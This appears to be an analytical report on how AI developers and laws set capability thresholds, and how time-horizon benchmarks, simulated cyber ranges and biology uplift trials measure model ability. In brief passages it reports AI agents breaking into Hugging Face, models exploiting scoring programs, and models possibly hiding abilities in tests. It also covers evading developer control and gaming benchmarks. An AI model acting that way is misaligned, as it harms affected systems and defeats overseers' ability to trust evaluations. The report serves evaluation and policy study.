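The policy counts both observed and expected acceleration, so Anthropic can act early. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and expectations for future models rather than observations of current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that the model did not meet the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both judgments can be true because one concerns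 a single model and the other the company's future research. But no one can test a future model, so outsiders have to trust the forecast or see the company's internal data.

Anthropic has admitted in an earlier filing that it did not always recognise significant acceleration immediately and might miss it in future, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw internal data and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models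 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Version 2.2 had a lower threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but said that ruling it out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Version 3.4 includes neither this threshold nor version 2.2's checkpoint for models that can do a wide range of software tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. The checkpoint was the part of version 2.2 closest to a threshold defined by tasks, and Anthropic regarded a model below it as safely below both of its research thresholds.

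### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

When OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, it defined its two general capability levels by their effects. High capability "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and Critical capability "could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". Testers would need more guidance to apply either phrase to a model, and OpenAI provides it in separate definitions for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

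The cybersecurity definitions refer mostly to ability. At High, a model removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyber operations, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of valuable security flaws. Although removing a bottleneck is an effect, testers can check whether a model can automate an attack on a given target. The Critical level, which OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra to have reached, also refers to finding flaws and carrying out attacks. In biology, a model is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help once connected to laboratory equipment.

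OpenAI also considers effects when it chooses which abilities to track. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the danger has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. This use of effects is legitimate because it determines which thresholds to write, not whether a model has crossed one. The definitions may soon change. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began to rewrite the framework in August 2026, after its own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

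Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if, in reference scenarios, it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm is the probability of harm multiplied by its size, so this level is close to a risk threshold.

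The framework has two levels for AI research. A model reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at a comparable cost. It reaches the acceleration level if people have used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. A model that nobody has used yet can reach the automation level but not the acceleration level, however capable it is.

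| Threshold | What a system must do | Words that refer to effect | Stated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | significantly help people with basic training to get and use chemical or biological weapons | potential for catastrophic damages | none in version 3.4 |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | replace a world-leading specialist in a well-funded weapons team | potential for harm on the scale of COVID-19 | comparison with the same team using the best AI of 2023 |
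| Anthropic, automated research | replace all its researchers, *or* bring dramatic acceleration | acceleration of AI progress | at most five times the cost, *or* double the baseline rate |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | give people with basic training meaningful help towards a known threat | none beyond making the threat | comparison with the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems, *or* carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | none beyond the attack itself | no numbers |
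| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical | be a superhuman research scientist, *or* speed up new generations of models | faster generations | none for "superhuman"; a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months |
| Google DeepMind, weapons | help people with low to medium resources | additional expected harm on a severe scale | reference scenarios |
| Google DeepMind, research acceleration | have contributed to faster AI development | substantially faster AI progress | comparison with historical rates, without a figure |
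| Google DeepMind, research automation | do all the work of any team improving AI | none | comparable cost |

### From an accepted risk to a level of ability

None of these companies has published a calculation that derives its thresholds from an acceptable level of harm. Koessler and colleagues recommend working back from an accepted level of risk. To do this, analysts would build a risk model that maps how a system could contribute to harm. They would then use the model to find the capability level at which the risk would exceed the accepted limit, and the safeguards that would bring the risk back within that limit.

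In an invented example, a government accepts at most an extra one-in-a-thousand chance per year that someone uses a certain model to carry out a mass-casualty attack. Let *N* be the number of groups that seriously attempt such an attack each year, *f* the share of them that gets help from the model despite its safeguards, and *d* the increase in a group's chance of success when it has that help. When the chances are small, the extra risk is approximately

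*N* × *f* × *d*.

If there are five such groups and the model has no safeguards, *f* is 1 and the risk reaches the limit when *d* is 0.001/5, or 0.02 percentage points. The developer has to add safeguards at that level of ability. If the safeguards keep out nine groups in ten, *f* falls to 0.1 and the risk stays within the limit until *d* reaches 0.2 percentage points, where a second threshold should require stronger safeguards.

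Nobody can measure such small changes in the success of real attacks, so experts would have to judge which score on proxy tasks corresponds to each change. The inputs are also uncertain. If the number of groups could be anywhere from one to 50, the first threshold could range from 0.1 down to 0.002 percentage points. All of this uncertainty carries over to the resulting capability threshold, even though it looks like a firm number.

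Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. They worry that a strict limit would also encourage companies to produce artificially low risk estimates. The calculation is still useful because analysts can do it before a particular release is at stake, and others can challenge each input. The company then only has to measure the model's ability at each release, which is easier than estimating the risk again.

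Regulators in other industries do use numerical limits. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. But nuclear engineers have decades of records of how pumps and valves fail.

### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment led by the nonprofit SaferAI, compared the policies of twelve companies with risk management in established industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The assessors used 65 weighted criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. They published a score for each company on each criterion, 780 in all, each with supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement, so that others could check their judgments.

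Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without tying them to any measurable condition. A company that adopted the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54% overall, but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, the area that includes thresholds. Companies could therefore improve a great deal by copying one another, but none yet offers a good example of how to set thresholds.

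The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do, and the assessors recorded whether a commitment was present more than how good it was. The assessors also acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Anthropic's 34% predates the February 2026 rewrite of its policy, so it doesn't apply to version 3.4.

### High-impact capabilities and training compute

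The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Despite the word "impact", this definition compares models by ability. The threshold therefore rises as the best models improve. The most advanced model always qualifies, even if it is harmless, and a dangerous model may fall below the threshold once others overtake it. The Act describes systemic risk itself in terms of effects, as a significant impact on the European market through a model's reach or its harm to health, safety, security, basic rights or society.

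The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which gives companies something definite to check. A provider can still argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The European Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Some of these concern what went into the model (the number of parameters, the data and the training compute), and others concern what it can do, such as its benchmark results, its autonomy and its ability to learn new tasks. The rest concern its reach, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. Reach affects how much damage a flaw could do, though it is unrelated to the model's abilities.

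A developer can calculate training compute when it plans the training run, before it has a model to test. A common estimate for a language model multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just under the EU threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. A regulator can check the figure against data centre records without having to predict the model's effects or rely on tests in which the model might hide its abilities.

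Training compute is convenient to measure but only loosely related to ability. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic assumed that algorithms became 2.8 times more efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations this year will take about 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> next year and 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> the year after, so a fixed threshold would miss increasingly capable models. Training compute also leaves out what a model gains from better tools or more time to reason when people use it. Anthropic tried to correct for efficiency by using "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. Either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements made after training led to full testing. But effective compute has to be estimated from trends, so it lacks much of the certainty that made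 compute attractive as a measure.

### Harm in California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and has stricter rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model providing expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

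New York's RAISE Act took a similar approach. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

These definitions do not require a regulator to wait for 50 deaths, since a risk can be foreseeable before anyone is hurt, but they do not specify how capable a model must be to pose that risk. SB 53 leaves that to the large developers, which must publish the thresholds they use to assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. They can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A violation is much harder to show when a company promises to act once a model can "significantly help"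 attackers than when it promises to act at a specific test score.

Companies have started to write separate documents for these laws. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic also deals with the statutory definitions separately from its own policy, in which "catastrophic risk" means the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. An accident that killed 60 people could therefore be catastrophic under California's definition but fall far short of Anthropic's definition.

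### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West object that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over the decision of how much harm to human life to accept. They argue that the public should make this decision through democratic deliberation, and that the risk limits societies came to accept for nuclear and defence systems should also apply to AI. They fear that developers who cite an arms race will settle for lower standards.

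Company policies give this objection some support. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and an outside trust must approve it only if the company's argument relies heavily on the risk that other developers' systems pose anyway. OpenAI had promised not to release any model above "medium" risk, but in April 2025 it said it might release even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, as Fortune (2025) reported. If several companies follow such a rule, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them, and the public has no say.

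The difficulty of estimating AI risks is a reason to express thresholds as abilities, but it does not give companies the right to choose them. Koessler and colleagues make the usual argument that nobody can yet estimate these risks well enough to apply a public limit directly, and the fiftyfold range in the invented calculation shows how serious the problem is. But they also consider regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, and Anthropic writes that third parties should ideally judge whether developers' safety arguments are good enough.

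The calculation also suggests that a legislature could set the acceptable probability, here one in a thousand, because that is a value judgment, while experts estimate the number of dangerous groups and the strength of the safeguards. California has made part of the value judgment by specifying the scale of harm, with figures of 50 people and $1 billion. It describes the acceptable probability of such an incident only through the words "foreseeable and material", so developers still choose the probability themselves.

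## Measuring ability by tasks: human time and simulated operations

To apply a checkpoint like Anthropic's former one for software tasks of two to eight hours, testers need to know how long each task is, how often the model must succeed, and how far off the result might be. METR's method, the best known, expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Another kind of test puts the model in a simulated operation, such as an attack on a purpose-built network, and counts how many steps it completes.

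### From tasks to a time horizon

The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a program that scores the result. One of the shortest tasks, picking out a certain type of file from four file names, takes a person three seconds. It takes a person nine minutes to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and eight hours to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

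METR then timed professionals, who had about five years of experience on average, on most of the tasks. They worked from the same instructions as the models. On the longer tasks, METR paid bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task is two hours long. If METR had no usable time for a task, a researcher estimated its length.

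Next, the model attempts each task about six to eight times, using software that lets it run commands and see the results. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, METR sets a pass mark representing human performance. Reviewers check suspicious successes in case the model exploited the scoring program instead of doing the task.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

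*P* = 1/(1 + exp(−*b*(log<sub>2</sub> *h* − log<sub>2</sub> *t*))).

Here *P* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, and the slope *b* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *P* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

Take a model with a 50% horizon of 320 minutes and an illustrative slope of 0.6. On tasks twice as long, it succeeds 35% of the time, and on tasks half as long, 65% of the time. To find its 80% horizon, we set *P* to 0.8. The odds of success are then four to one, so

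0.6 × log<sub>2</sub>(320/*t*) = ln 4 ≈ 1.386.

This gives log<sub>2</sub>(320/*t*) ≈ 2.31, so *t* is 320/2<sup>2.31</sup>, or about 65 minutes. The same model therefore has a horizon of more than five hours or about one hour, depending on the success rate required.

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The philosopher Toby Ord also notes this gap in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If a model had a half-life, with the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task's length, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, or 103 minutes in the example. The measured gap is wider, so models start to fail on shorter tasks than a constant rate of mistakes would suggest.

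According to METR's page of measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. People often mistake the time horizon for the length of time an AI system can work unattended.

### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

In January 2026 METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 models (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). In March METR corrected a mistake in the curve fitting. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists later values from METR's data file. The intervals are 95% confidence intervals.

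| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Interval | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | January |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes | January |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours | January |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours | January |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours | January |
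| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours | corrected |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours | corrected |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours | corrected |

METR estimated the horizon of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. When METR added the model on 8 May 2026, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. According to Metavert, the May update was still the latest on 6 October, although METR had published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol in June without treating them as robust.

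The trend is clearer than any single value. In the January results, the 50% horizon doubled about every 196 days measured from 2019, every 131 days from 2023, and every 89 days from 2024. Tasks that are unusually easy for models raise every model's horizon, so they distort the trend less than the individual values. But the critical essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that the method cannot separate models that plainly differ. The intervals for GPT-4 and the much more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months later, overlap substantially.

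The longest horizons are the least certain because METR has few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, none takes longer than 30 hours, and METR has timed people on only five of those 31. A 16-hour horizon therefore depends on a handful of tasks, most of them with estimated lengths. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the enlarged set "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could do most of it.

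METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains the March correction. The fitting procedure had included a penalty that favoured shallow slopes. With a shallow slope, the curve for a strong model falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the penalty made its horizon too long. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

The choice of curve can also produce odd results. When METR altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though this was better than its real performance. The curve can fit occasional failures on very easy tasks only by becoming shallower, which also raises the success rate it predicts on very long tasks. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

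### Wording a threshold in hours

A legislator could use this scale to set a threshold that a model crosses if its 80% time horizon on METR's 228 tasks is at least eight hours, after testers have spent no more than two weeks of an engineer's time on elicitation. The task set, the pass marks and the professionals' completion times provide most of what such a threshold needs. The legislator would still have to specify the fitting procedure and a rule for handling error.

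The required success rate can change the date when a model first crosses a threshold by many months. With a one-hour threshold and a 50% success rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have crossed in February 2025. At 80%, Claude Opus 4.5 would have fallen short at 49 minutes, and GPT-5.2 would have crossed in December 2025 at 66 minutes. If the 80% horizon is *r* times shorter than the 50% horizon and horizons double every *D* days, the delay is about *D* × log<sub>2</sub> *r*. With *D* at 131 days and *r* at 5, the delay is 304 days, or ten months, which matches the gap between February and December.

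The two measures can also grow at different speeds. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon more than doubled, from 4.9 to 12 hours, but the 80% horizon rose only from 49 to 70 minutes. An official who followed only the 80% horizon would have seen a much smaller gain in ability than one who followed the 50% horizon.

However, METR derives the 80% figure from the same curve as the 50% figure, and that curve has only two adjustable numbers, so the 80% figure is not an independent measurement. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by one of the method's main authors, warns that a model's 80% horizon can fall because the model has become better at very long tasks, so a model could improve and drop back below the threshold. A commenter on *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* thinks that estimates of 80% horizons still depend heavily on the statistician's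 prior assumptions.

Even an 80% success rate is far too low for some work. METR notes that certain tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. With the illustrative slope of 0.6, a model whose 50% horizon is 320 minutes would have a 99% horizon of about a minute and a half. The present tasks can't measure this properly, because that would take around 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If a mistake in the scoring program made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could succeed on more than 98%, so every model would have a 99% horizon of zero.

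The rule for handling measurement error matters just as much. Suppose the threshold is a 50% horizon of eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 crossed it in February 2026 by the central estimate. A cautious regulator might treat a model as past the threshold whenever the upper end of its interval reaches eight hours, which would include Claude Opus 4.5, released three months earlier. A regulator who wanted firm proof would require the lower end to reach eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 would not qualify because its lower end is 5.3 hours.

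The choice of tasks and curve can by itself determine whether a model crosses a threshold. METR has kept most of its tasks private so that developers cannot train on them. On the private tasks alone, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is seven hours and 11 minutes instead of nearly 12 hours, which would put it below the eight-hour threshold. METR traces most of the difference to a few public tasks about optimising AI research code. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and they resemble others that the model does well on. Using other reasonable curves changes the model's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of two.

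Developers could also exploit the small number of tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks in the original set took between one and four hours, the range the best models' time horizons passed through in 2025, and the topics of those tasks were public. A company that trained its model on those topics, even unintentionally, could lengthen the model's time horizon without improving the model much elsewhere.

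Elicitation also affects the results. METR gave o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet two to three weeks of engineering work each, and most other models much less. In January 2026 it compared two sets of testing software on the same tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes with the first and 164 with the second, while o3 had 94 with the first and 78 with the second. Much of this may be chance, but o3's success rate differed by more than chance would explain. The threshold should therefore name the testing software or, better, require the best result from several.

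To estimate when models will pass much higher thresholds, Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to a horizon of one working month (167 hours). Their central estimate was mid-2029, or much sooner if the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends more recent trend lines to a working day, week, month and year, leaving out models with horizons above 16 hours. It describes the results as extrapolations and warns that their ranges do not include the uncertainty in METR's tasks. There is also no agreed test for horizons of a month or a year. METR's tasks involve no colleagues or managers, so they leave open whether a model with a three-year horizon would have to work alone for three years or could ask for feedback.

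### Simulated operations and milestones

Separate tasks do not show whether a model can sustain an operation in which every step depends on the previous ones, so testers can simulate the whole operation. For cyberattacks, they use a range, an isolated network with computers, user accounts and deliberate weaknesses, which a model can attack without harming anyone. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses a range with a 32-step attack.

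Testers can score such an attack by how often the model completes it or by how far it gets. To measure how far it gets, they define milestones in advance, such as entering the network, obtaining an administrator's password, or reaching a protected database, and record each one the model achieves. Suppose a model has the same chance of success at each of 32 steps and has to stop when it fails.

| Chance of success at each step | Complete attacks | Average steps completed |
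|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 4.0 |
| 90% | 3% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 |
| 98% | 52% | 23.3 |

In ten runs, the models with 80% and 90% success at each step would probably both complete no attacks, although the better one gets more than twice as far. The milestones show that difference while complete attacks are still rare. They also give warning of how quickly the completion rate can rise, since improving from 90% to 98% at each step raises it from 3% to 52%.

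However, the average number of milestones completed can hide whether a model is able to finish the whole attack. Suppose one model always completes 16 steps and then gets stuck, while another completes all 32 in half of its runs and none in the other half. Both average 16 steps, but only the second can carry out the attack on its own. Testers should publish how far each run got as well as the average.

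Counting steps also treats them as equally hard. If the first 16 steps would take an expert three hours and the last 16 would take 17 hours, a model that stops halfway has completed 50% of the steps but only 15% of the work. Weighting each milestone by human time would correct this and bring the score closer to METR's scale, but it would also add the uncertainty in those times to the score.

Kwa and colleagues found that using graded scores instead of passes and failures raised the 50% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from about an hour to nearly two hours. They thought graded scores gave more information from the eight-hour tasks but made recent models look too capable, because on most tasks it is easier to average half marks than to match a person half the time.

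A threshold for a range could use both scores. A regulator might require strong safeguards once a model completes the whole attack in at least 10% of its runs, and closer testing once it gets past step 20 in half of them. Ten runs would be too few to apply the 10% rule reliably.

The realism of a range also depends on its defences. If nobody is monitoring the network, a model can act conspicuously without consequences. Suppose a model never fails a step, but each step on a monitored network has a 5% chance of alerting the staff. The model would complete all 32 steps unnoticed only 19% of the time. Testers can add monitoring to the simulation, provided they specify it.

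### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are neater than most paid work. A program scores the result, the surroundings rarely change unless the model changes them, a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt, and no other people are involved. Ord remarks that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward, works best on tasks that a program can score. Developers can train models on tasks like these, so time horizons may overstate what the models can do on other work.

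METR tested part of this objection. It rated its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the task came from real life, used up a limited resource or involved an irreversible mistake. The tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above eight, whereas writing a good research paper would score between nine and 15. Each additional point lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points compared with what the task's length would predict. But progress was equally fast on the messier half of the tasks. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both halves.

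This is good evidence that the trend extends beyond the cleanest tasks, but none of METR's tasks were as messy as ordinary research, where the trend could be slower. METR later found that models performed substantially worse when it judged their results as a whole instead of scoring them automatically. It therefore says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do every eight-hour job.

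Horizons also differ greatly between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a version of the method to other tasks, including self-driving and computer use. METR reports that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models were poor at interpreting images. If that ratio still held, a model with a 12-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of seven to 18 minutes on such tasks. METR also found exponential growth in the other fields, so it defends the general trend, but it does not claim that one horizon applies to all work, and thresholds should therefore be set for a specific field.

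In some fields, human time may not be a useful scale. When METR tried the method on questions about videos, the time people needed was only weakly related to whether models succeeded. OpenAI found no relation between models' success on freelance programming jobs and what the jobs paid, which should roughly reflect the hours they take. METR does not know why pay and success were unrelated.

The length of a task depends on who is timed. METR asked outside contractors to repeat repairs that its staff had already made to its own software, and the contractors took five to 18 times longer. AI models' results matched the contractors' times much better than the staff's. For example, adding simple comments to ten files took the staff less than five minutes and a contractor about an hour and a half, and no model fully completed the job in about 30 attempts. METR therefore advises people to read a two-hour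 task as two hours of work for a new employee or a freelancer, rather than for someone who knows the project.

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* also questions the human times. It points out that people could abandon a task when they were getting nowhere, that METR mostly stopped them after about eight hours, and that only successful attempts counted. This makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because the slowest people drop out of the average. METR replies that people often failed for reasons that do not apply to models, such as boredom or the chance to earn more on another task. It agrees that it may have underestimated the length of some long tasks, in which case models are better than their horizons suggest.

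METR has since identified an error in the other direction. A single human time is typically within a factor of three of a task's true length, and a researcher's estimate within a factor of four. With measurements this noisy, the tasks that appear longest are more likely to have had their lengths overestimated, which lengthens the horizons of the best models. A rough adjustment lowers the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40%, but METR considers this very uncertain. METR also used the method it applies to models to calculate a time horizon for the people it had timed, which came to about an hour and a half. It considers that figure artificially low because its payments encouraged people to give up early, and it does not treat the human and AI horizons as comparable.

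Even with accurate times, some doublings of the horizon would matter more than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Their curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's type of curve did. They found that tasks taking humans two to 30 minutes are about equally hard for models. A model can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

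Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in horizons, but their result affects where to put a threshold. A model needs only a small improvement to go from a little below 15 minutes to well above it, so a threshold there would separate models that are almost equally capable. A threshold of two or four hours would better separate models that differ in capability. Nobody knows whether there is another flat stretch beyond 30 hours, where METR has no tasks.

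## Measuring how much a system helps people: uplift trials

METR's tasks and the simulated attacks measure what a model does by itself, but thresholds such as OpenAI's High level for biology concern what people can do with its help. To measure this uplift, researchers need to compare similar groups of people with and without the model. Suppose 100 beginners work with a model and eight complete a project. If eight beginners in a similar group without the model also complete it, the model made no visible difference, but if none do, it probably helped.

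Researchers need to run a randomised controlled trial, which assigns access to the AI system by chance, because people who choose to use AI may be more skilled or more eager. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that organisations use "uplift" in conflicting ways. Some researchers count any improvement in human performance, the UK AI Security Institute looks at help with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used the word for the improvement from one model version to the next. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow.

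### Ratio and difference

Uplift can mean the ratio *p*<sub>1</sub>/*p*<sub>0</sub> or the difference *p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>, where *p*<sub>1</sub> is the share of people who succeed with the system and *p*<sub>0</sub> is the share who succeed without it. The two measures can rank systems differently, as these invented figures show.

| | Without the system | With it | Ratio | Difference |
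|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A, hard task | 1% | 4% | 4 | 3 points |
| System B, easier task | 20% | 40% | 2 | 20 points |

The two measures can rank the systems differently only when the control groups have different success rates. If both systems were compared with the same control group, the one with more successes would score higher on both measures. But developers usually choose their own tasks and participants, so anyone comparing their results has this problem.

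Koessler and colleagues recommend stating added risk as a difference, because the same percentage rise means many more extra deaths from a common cause, such as heart attacks, than from a rare one, such as shark attacks. A ratio may still be more useful for extrapolating from a proxy task. If 20% of beginners can complete a harmless exercise but only one in 10,000 could make a weapon, a system that doubles success on the exercise to 40% is very unlikely to raise the share who could make a weapon by 20 percentage points. It might double that share to two in 10,000, though that is also an assumption.

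### Designing a trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help for beginners in a biology laboratory. The trial ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025, with 153 participants and 39 four-hour sessions.

The trial defined novices as adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main methods. Most were undergraduates, half of them from biological fields and 18% from the humanities or other non-scientific subjects. OpenAI's definition of a novice requires a basic relevant technical background, which some of that 18% probably lacked, so even a perfect trial of this group would not quite show whether a system meets OpenAI's threshold.

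The 76 people in the control group could use search engines, textbooks and videos, and could read online forums but not post in them. Firewalls blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries on search pages. The other 77 had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone received four hours of training in using such models before being randomly assigned to a group.

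*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, points out that people in a control group may use commercial AI tools after hours, especially if they can earn a bonus. This makes uplift look smaller. For example, if 10% of people succeed without a model and 30% succeed with one, the true difference is 20 points and the ratio is three. If a quarter of the control group secretly use a model, its success rate rises to 15%, so the measured difference falls to 15 points and the ratio to two. In Hong and colleagues' exit survey, four people in the control group admitted using AI occasionally, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

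Asking beginners to make a weapon would be unethical, so the researchers used five harmless tasks that resemble parts of building a virus. Three formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants received a goal and a list of materials, some of them irrelevant, but no instructions. They did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain the materials or join the steps into one project. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), industry guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, notes that informational help may not overcome such practical obstacles. It would use its threshold mainly to trigger further assessment or safeguards.

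Success on the main outcome meant completing all three core tasks. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group they came from. After the study, but before learning who had been in which group, the researchers lowered the pass mark for one task because they had supplied too little material for the original mark to be realistic. They also recorded partial progress. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a much smaller pilot, argues that researchers should measure success at many points instead of relying on one yes-or-no result.

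The number of participants depends on the effect the researchers hope to detect. A standard approximation for each group is

*n* ≈ (*z*<sub>α</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)² × [*p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>) + *p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)]/(*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>)².

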